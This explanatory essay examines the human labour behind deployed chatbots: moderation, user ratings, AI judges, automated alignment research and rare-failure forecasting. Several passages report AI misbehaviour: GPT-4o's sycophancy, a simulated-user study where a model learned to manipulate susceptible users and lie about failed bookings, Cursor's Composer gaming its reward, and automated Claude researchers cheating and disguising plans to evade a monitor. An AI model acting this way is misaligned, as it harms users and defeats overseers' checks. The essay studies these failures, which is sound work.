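OpenAI's account of its moderation in the EU in 2024 describes some of the work people do once a chatbot is in use. Moderators examined images and videos that classifiers had flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. People typically reviewed violations that could lead to users losing their accounts, and a person considered any appeal. Other staff looked for new patterns of abuse, such as fraud, or checked the classifiers' output for mistakes. Looking for new patterns is part of finding new kinds of failure,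 and checking classifiers is a form of measurement. The flagged material, account decisions and appeals are casework, which should grow with the number of users.

The possible scale is easiest to see in the most serious conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If N is the number of weekly users, s the share whose conversations need attention and m the minutes that a reviewer spends on each person, then with a 40-hour week of 2,400 minutes

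reviewers needed = N × s × m / 2,400

At 1.2 billion users, a share of 0.15% is 1.8 million people a week. Reading their conversations, at ten minutes per person, would take 300,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 7,500 reviewers. At 100 million users, it would take 625 reviewers.

This calculation is an illustration. No source states that a person reads each of these conversations, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page from May 2026, says only that the company's team "may review flagged content". The 0.15% is an early estimate that OpenAI warned could change materially, and people who have joined since may differ from those it measured. The ten minutes is a guess. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, holidays, training and second opinions, all of which would raise the number.

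If a person read every such case, each million users would generate about 13,000 hours of reading a year. At around nine million users, this one category would take as much labour as all the comparisons for Llama 2. If a person read only one case in 100, the two would be equal at around 900 million users. Whether human work grows in step with the number of users therefore depends mostly on what share of cases the developer sends to people. Software can change that share a great deal, but the work will still grow in proportion to users unless the share falls to zero or keeps shrinking.

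Even the number of cases does not have to grow in step with the number of users. OpenAI sends reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED article from December 2025. OpenAI put the figure for the first half of 2025 at 75,027, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, reports rose 79-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled. Over the next year, reports rose by 69%, although weekly users more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026.

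Abuse is very unlikely to have become 20 times as common per user in a single year. The first jump more likely came from better detection, a wider reporting policy or new ways to upload images, and OpenAI may also send several reports about the same user or image. So the share s in the formula depends on what a company looks for as well as on what its users do.

These reports also show how little work people may have when a company sends them only a narrow class of cases. If each report took ten minutes, handling all those from the first half of 2026 would occupy about 20 people full time. The real number of people must be higher, since moderators also examine flagged images that turn out to be legal, but it would reach thousands only if there were a great many false alarms.

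### What happened at TikTok

Social platforms have dealt with harmful material from hundreds of millions of people for longer than chatbot developers have. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and TikTok has now done so for several years while its audience kept growing.

The moderator counts below for 2023 and early 2024 come from Kroet (2024), writing for Euronews. The matching user figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* and The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* covers late 2024, and Social Media Today reported the latest numbers in August 2026. The last column is calculated from these figures.

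| Period | Monthly EU users | EU moderators | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 135.9 million | 6,287 | 46 |
| January–June 2024 | 150 million | 6,354 | 42 |
| July–December 2024 | 159.1 million | 5,807 | 36 |
| July–December 2025 | 178 million | 3,674 | 21 |
| January–June 2026 | 189 million | 3,738 | 20 |

TikTok's EU audience grew by 39% while its moderation staff shrank by 41%. If the staff had grown in proportion to the audience, TikTok would have had about 8,700 moderators by 2026, more than twice as many as it reported. In the first half of 2026, TikTok took down roughly 104 million uploads, and software removed 94.1% of them without any human review.

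TikTok's language figures fit the idea that variety sets a minimum level of staffing that depends little on the number of users. In the autumn of 2023, according to Euronews (2023), about a third of its EU moderators worked in English, around 860 in German and more than 650 in French. It also had moderators who could read Turkish and Arabic, which many people in the EU use although neither is an official language there. Kroet found that in early 2024 TikTok cut the number of moderators working in English, French and German and added people without an assigned language. It still had nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish, but it claimed to cover at least one official language of every member state, a claim it can make because English is also official in Malta and Ireland.

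Small languages are expensive because round-the-clock cover needs a minimum number of staff, however light the workload. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Covering 24 languages this way takes about 100 people, who are a minor expense for a company with 189 million European users but could be most of the staff of a small one.

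TikTok's numbers show that a service can grow for years while employing fewer moderators, but not that its users stay as well protected. TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in late 2024, but it measured this itself. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight large platforms, found that automation was associated with faster decisions. The EU's public database of decisions doesn't record the language of the content, so the study couldn't test whether automated moderation works worse in some languages, such as Estonian, than in English.

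The removal counts are also hard to compare over time. Social Media Today reported almost 24.5 million TikTok removals for the first half of 2025, whereas the total for the second half was 112 million. A change in counting rules seems a better explanation than a sudden increase in bad videos. According to the European Commission's index of platform transparency reports, reporting formats varied widely until the first standardised reports in February 2026.

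Other differences limit what a chatbot developer can learn from TikTok. A video may reach millions of people, so removing it early prevents a lot of harm at once, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually has one reader. Platform moderators also judge material that the company didn't produce and can't improve. A chatbot developer's model writes half of every conversation, and the developer can correct a fault for all users by changing the model. That should make casework on the chatbot's own mistakes easier to reduce than casework on videos. Changing the model helps less with problems that users bring to the conversation, such as an intention to harm themselves, and a private chat about such a problem may take longer to review than a short clip.

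The staff counts also cover only moderation. They leave out the people who label examples for TikTok's classifiers, and that work may have grown while the number of moderators fell. The counts don't measure hours worked either.

### What chatbot developers publish

No chatbot developer appears to have published figures comparing the hours of human work it uses with its number of users. The closest sources are the narrative parts of the companies' EU filings. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says it combines automated tools with human intervention. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes human trainers who review Claude's responses during training, and classifiers, also versions of Claude, that check for violations during use. Neither document gives a headcount or a number of hours. The accompanying standardised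 data files cover moderation, so even a complete set would leave out the annotators who train the models.

OpenAI will soon have to report more. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with that status, and gave OpenAI four months to meet the stricter rules. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. TikTok had an audience of the same size in late 2024, when it employed 5,807 moderators for the region.

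However, the new status may not produce a comparable figure for ChatGPT. *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, treats the duty to report moderators by language as covering search engines as well as platforms. But the text of Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires both to publish regular reports and requires the staff breakdown only from "very large online platforms". On that wording, TikTok has to disclose how many of its moderators work in German, but OpenAI may not have to.

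## Can users or AI systems take over the annotators' work?

Users and AI models can do most of the comparing that developers pay annotators for, and far more cheaply. Users rate answers for free, and an AI judge costs a few cents per comparison. But users tend to reward answers that please them, as OpenAI found in April 2025, and an AI judge may miss the same faults as the model it is judging. People still have to decide what counts as a good answer and check that the ratings from users and AI judges match it.

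### How a rating becomes a reward

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected ratings in May 2023. Each answer had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and clicking either opened a comment box with checkboxes based on the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless". Users who asked for a second answer could mark it as better than, worse than or the same as the first, so OpenAI got a preference comparison without paying an annotator.

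A thumbs rating contains less information than a comparison because the user has seen only one answer, but a reward model can still learn from it. One way is to keep the Bradley–Terry formula and replace the second answer's score with a constant c:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − c)))

An answer whose score r equals c has an even chance of a thumbs-up. Training adjusts the scores to fit users' clicks, as it would fit annotators' choices. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on answers that people liked or disliked.

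The number of ratings grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and users rate one answer in 1,000. The developer would receive a million ratings a day, and within a day and a half it would have as many ratings as Meta had comparisons for Llama 2.

The people who click the feedback buttons are not a random sample of users. Of the 526 people who answered Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, although recruiting through AI forums and a paid survey site probably affected those figures. The buttons also limit what users can express. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot should never give advice on divorce can only mark down one piece of advice. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the buttons encourage users to judge performance quickly and individually, and discourage discussion between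 them.

Annotators also work under written instructions, which may tell them to rank a true answer above a pleasant one. Users have no such instructions, and they often can't tell which answer is true because they were asking about something they didn't know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user ratings involves GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. Reinforcement learning combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

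The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If w is the user ratings' share of the total weight, the candid answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

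OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model, which ran it on fixed sets of test prompts before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

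The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to flatter would also do well in this test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

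In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and experiments. It would also offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

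In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time thumbs data had influenced the model in this way. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI had already used feedback from ChatGPT's interface to help train the reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. But that feedback concerned factual errors, and OpenAI combined it with additional labelled comparisons. Rewarding approval itself may have been riskier.

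OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report what would have happened without the thumbs signal. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The case therefore doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the flattery, but it shows that a company with offline tests, A/B tests and expert reviewers could still release a model that flattered its users.

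### Models that learn whom to flatter

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days because so many people noticed the flattery. A model that flattered only the people most likely to enjoy it would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can produce such a model, at least with simulated users.

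The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and supplied the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings: a therapy-style chat, a booking service, advice on risky choices and political questions. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings before using the improved version in the next round.

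When harmful answers could win over every simulated user, the chatbot learned to give such answers within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence. The booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when its software had returned an error, because users couldn't see the error and would give a good rating.

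The team then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This happens because a chatbot earns more reward by treating users differently. Suppose that 98 of 100 users give +1 to sensible advice and −1 to harmful encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, while one that gives each group the response it prefers earns 100. The average rating rises only from 0.96 to 1, too little to alarm anyone, but training keeps pushing the chatbot towards this behaviour. If such conversations made up 1% of all traffic, the failure rate for the whole service would be 0.02%, which could easily be within a limit the developer had set.

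One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

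The other remedy was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations with harmful answers before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that trained the chatbot to avoid the rejected answers. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to reject this, and a user would be less likely to notice it.

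These experiments involved no real users, and the largest model in them had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot today. The team chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it from real people. In the main version, the prompts made the susceptible users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, although the team reports that the effect did not depend on this wording. A real chatbot has other clues about which users are susceptible, including their messages and stored memories of earlier chats.

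Annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If users replace annotators, the developer saves money, but the model then has information about the person whose approval it is trained to win.

### Products that retrain on live use

At least one company now retrains its models on live use several times a day, although the idea of a chatbot that learns continually from the public has had a bad reputation since Tay. The company, Cursor, makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day and that the company used programmers' choices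 as rewards.

In Jain's simplified example, the model should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the highest-scoring policy makes no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. Releasing an updated model and collecting enough data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

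*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

The training also taught Composer to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in training on real use, because real users notice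 when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

That argument depends on users being able to notice when an answer is bad. Programmers can run the code, and they will delete it if it doesn't work. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to quit a job may not discover for months that the advice was bad, and may have thanked the chatbot at the time. Cursor's results are therefore good evidence for learning from users on tasks that users can check, but they provide little evidence about personal advice.

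Frequent updates also leave less time for human checks. Cursor runs automated tests on each version before release. If a panel of people needed a week to assess a version, Cursor could have released more than 30 others in that time.

Developers can learn from what users write as well as from what they click or accept. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people guide a model through a game in which it had to pick out the right abstract shapes. When the model chose wrongly, players naturally said so or rephrased their instructions. The original version of the model then read the transcripts and marked each move as good or bad based on what the player wrote next. After six rounds of play and retraining, the model completed 82% of games successfully, up from 31%, without any extra labels from annotators.

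The method worked because a model can recognise "no, not that one" as a rejection even when it can't identify the shape. The method also gets feedback from users who would never press a rating button. But the players were paid crowdworkers who knew which shapes they wanted. A flattered user may reply "thank you, that's exactly what I needed to hear", and the method would count that as a success.

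### Letting a model do the comparing

AI feedback avoids some of these problems because an AI judge can follow written rules and has no feelings that the chatbot could flatter. The first well-known method of this kind was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, which uses a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. In the first stage, a model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises each answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains the reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both human and AI judgments.

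This left open whether AI feedback alone could match human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google with models from the PaLM 2 family. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model acting as judge read an instruction, a text and two possible responses, and in some versions explained its reasoning before choosing. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2" as its preference. Models can favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers ran each pair through the judge twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The reward model learned from these probabilities instead of people's choices.

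Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to one that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue. For the model trained on human feedback, the figures were 73% and 64%. The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. On prompts that tested for harm, people judged 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after fine-tuning alone.

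The harmlessness result favours AI feedback, but the measure gives refusals the top score, so it doesn't show which model was more useful. The human preferences in Anthropic's harmlessness data were also noisy, because Anthropic had mostly left its annotators to decide what "harmless" meant. An AI judge might train a model better than these annotators if it applied one interpretation consistently.

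Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, against $0.67 for a human one. They based the human figure on an annotator reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, and the AI figure on two runs of GPT-4 at 2023 prices. At these rates, the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2 would cost about $85,000 with an AI judge and $950,000 with people. This is an illustration, since Meta's conversations had different lengths. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the AI judge. Human labels can cost far more than $0.67, as the vendors' rates for specialists show.

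These results are dated, because much stronger models have replaced the ones Lee and colleagues used. But the experiments were unusually direct, because people judged the final answers. In most later work, models do much of the final judging too.

### From grading answers to repairing models

By 2025 and 2026, developers were using written rules and AI graders for more than comparing two answers. A grader can score a single answer against a rule, or against a checklist like those experts write for annotation companies. OpenAI uses its Model Spec in both training rewards and testing. The GPT-4o case shows the limits of a written rule. In April 2025 the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy and one of the reward signals encouraged it.

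Researchers have also begun to automate the search for repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for the future problem of people having to supervise models more capable than they are.

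Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The copies of Claude closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the training system it uses for its products.

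In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) addressed ten of the faults that safety training is meant to correct, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train a small open model to behave better. They read the research literature, proposed methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and shared the results.

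Each fault had three to five public tests. The researchers measured progress on a test as the share of the gap that a method closed between the original score and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, has closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the automated researchers had to improve on every test. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

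According to Anthropic, the automated researchers' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The methods also helped on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, their proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the automated researchers, although the best human proposal came much closer. Chen and colleagues estimated that each copy of the AI cost about $4 an hour, before computing costs for training, and they paid the people $150 an hour.

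The contest wasn't equal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the AI's best result came from around 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat. Still, each attempt takes so few resources that making 150 of them is realistic.

The researchers then gave the job to Claude Sonnet 5, asking it to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training on desirable behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, closed 72%.

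This doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 chose the solution that scored highest on Petri, a tool that uses AI models to put another model through difficult conversations and grade its behaviour. The figures of 65% and 72% also come from Petri, and a method chosen for its score on one test will usually look better on that test than on others. The score covered only the ten faults, and the study didn't check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks.

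Even so, the results suggest that a developer might need hardly any new human comparisons to fix a known fault that has good tests. In the main experiments, the rules banned the automated researchers from copying answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used answers that the model in training had written itself. Chen and colleagues do, however, expect people to choose or build the tests.

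### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The main objection to AI judges is that they may share the errors of the models they train. Developers train most models on similar text, and sometimes the judge and the trainee are versions of the same model. If both accept a confident but false medical claim, the judge will reward it and the trainee will make more such claims. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback can pass on and amplify a judge's biases.

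A judge's overall accuracy gives little protection against this. If a judge picks the wrong answer at random in 20% of comparisons, the better kind of answer still wins most of the time, and with enough comparisons the reward model learns the right preference. If another judge is always wrong about medication but right about everything else, and medication makes up 2% of the comparisons, that judge is 98% accurate but teaches the chatbot to give bad advice about medication.

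Asking the same AI judge several times doesn't help much either. A majority vote among annotators corrects careless mistakes because different people make different ones, but three copies of a judge that make identical mistakes are no more reliable than one. In one test, Lee and colleagues had the judge produce 16 varied explanations for each comparison and averaged the resulting preferences, and its agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

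A judge from a different developer may have different blind spots, but it can still miss things. Williams and colleagues used a filter from OpenAI on a chatbot from Meta, and it failed to catch many of the subtler manipulations. In the August 2026 study, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and a monitor running on the same model approved the code. Opus 4.8 also reviewed suspected cheating afterwards and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, copies resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the monitor. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it adds that future models may not.

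The objection has limits, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a model can sometimes improve by learning from its own judgments. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the trainee started as the same model, and people preferred the trained version's answers to the original's 66% of the time. Human judges also share blind spots. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, and Williams and colleagues cite research in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions. None of these experiments measures how often judges and trainees make the same mistake, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

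The usual reply is that people can audit a sample of the AI's judgments, which takes far less time than making them all. If an AI judge makes a million comparisons and people repeat a random 2,000 of them at five minutes each, the audit takes about 170 hours. Repeating the full set would take more than 83,000 hours. If the people and the judge disagree on 25% of the sample, their disagreement rate across all million comparisons is very likely to be within two percentage points of that.

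But a disagreement rate of 25% is harder to interpret, because InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another about as often. Lee and colleagues' judge matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The judge may still be less reliable than a person, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, which should be easier. The auditors have to discuss the disputed cases or consult an expert to find out who is wrong.

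They also have to look at where the disagreements occur. In the medication example, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 questions about medication, and the judge would be wrong on all of them. Auditors would spot this pattern if they sorted the errors by subject, but not if they looked only at the judge's overall accuracy, which would be 98%. If the subject came up only once in 10,000 comparisons, the sample would probably contain no examples, and the auditors would have to search for them. Auditors will also miss any error they can't recognise, whichever sample they check.

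### What people still have to do

Somebody has to decide what the judges should reward. Cheap labels make this decision more important, because a badly chosen rule can now produce a million wrong comparisons overnight. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers improved behaviour on ten faults that people had selected, which did not include, for example, political bias. If a new kind of fault appears after a product change, an automated researcher cannot work on it until someone has noticed it and made a test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that models could eventually turn a few examples of a new fault into a test, or predict which faults are likely to appear. People would then have fewer tests to build, but they would still have to decide whether the behaviour was a fault.

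Users' ratings can't settle that question, because a rating shows only whether someone liked an answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu want AI companies to hold lasting discussions with the public about what chatbots are for, instead of collecting more preferences. They concede that discussing the rules for a chatbot's answers would not fundamentally change who has power over it.

Disputed cases also need people. If an AI judge gives probabilities, a developer can use them to find near-ties and send those to human reviewers. If 5% of a million comparisons were close, reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 4,200 hours, or two people working full time for a year. The reviewers would also have to check some of the comparisons where the judge gave one answer a high probability, because mistakes among those would not show up as near-ties. For high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment,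 Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard.

All this takes far fewer people than comparing every pair of answers, but those people need more skill and more authority. In April 2025 OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. They couldn't say exactly what, and under the rules at the time their doubts were not enough to stop the launch.

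## How much can be found before release?

Developers test a new model on far fewer prompts than it will receive after release. An evaluation set typically holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A fault can therefore be too rare to appear in any test and still reach users every day.

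If each message has the same small probability r of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n messages is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in a million messages has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 messages. The chance rises to 63% for a million messages and 99.995% for ten million.

The formula also shows that a test with no failures doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures about 5% of the time. A developer that finds none in 1,000 prompts can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service with a billion messages a day could still have up to about three million failures a day.

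Random sampling works well for measuring a known and fairly common fault, but rare faults soon require too many samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a failure's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no failures. Such a sample can't be used to tell a one-in-ten-billion failure from one ten billion times rarer. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how close a model comes to failing on prompts it seems to handle well, and to replay very large numbers of real conversations.

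### Forecasting from near misses

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can get 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, which here is 0.001. A test that samples one answer per prompt would almost always record this prompt as safe. The elicitation probability is more informative because it distinguishes a prompt that nearly works from one that would succeed once in a billion attempts.

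Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more prompts people send, the higher the highest of these is likely to be, and the method relies on a regularity in how it rises. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The researchers estimate how rare each of the highest scores in the evaluation set is, for example that one prompt in 1,000 scores at least that high. When they plot the score that one prompt in n reaches against log n, the points for the highest scores often fall close to a straight line. They extend this line to forecast the highest scores among larger numbers of prompts than anyone has tested.

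Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be, gives a reason to expect a line. In this theory, the largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line. They offer reasons to expect it in language models, but the main support is that it often fits their data.

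Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts (the numbers here are invented). One prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. The score rises by about 0.29 between these two points, so the line rises by the same amount for every further tenfold increase in prompts.

| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
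|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 | forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of its 1,000 prompts, it would probably have seen no failures. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce a failure about once in 50 attempts. The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points, so a single odd prompt affects it less.

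### How accurate the forecasts were

To check a forecast, researchers need a "deployment" small enough to measure in full. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts that might draw out the answer. The researchers divided these into small sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to represent the evaluation and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent deployment. They then used the scores in a small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each large one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

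Across all these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

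The direction of the errors also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can leave a real failure undetected, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or send auditors to the wrong place. The straight-line method still gave underestimates 34% of the time, but for a developer worried about dangerous instructions that is an improvement on the bell curve, which did so 72% of the time.

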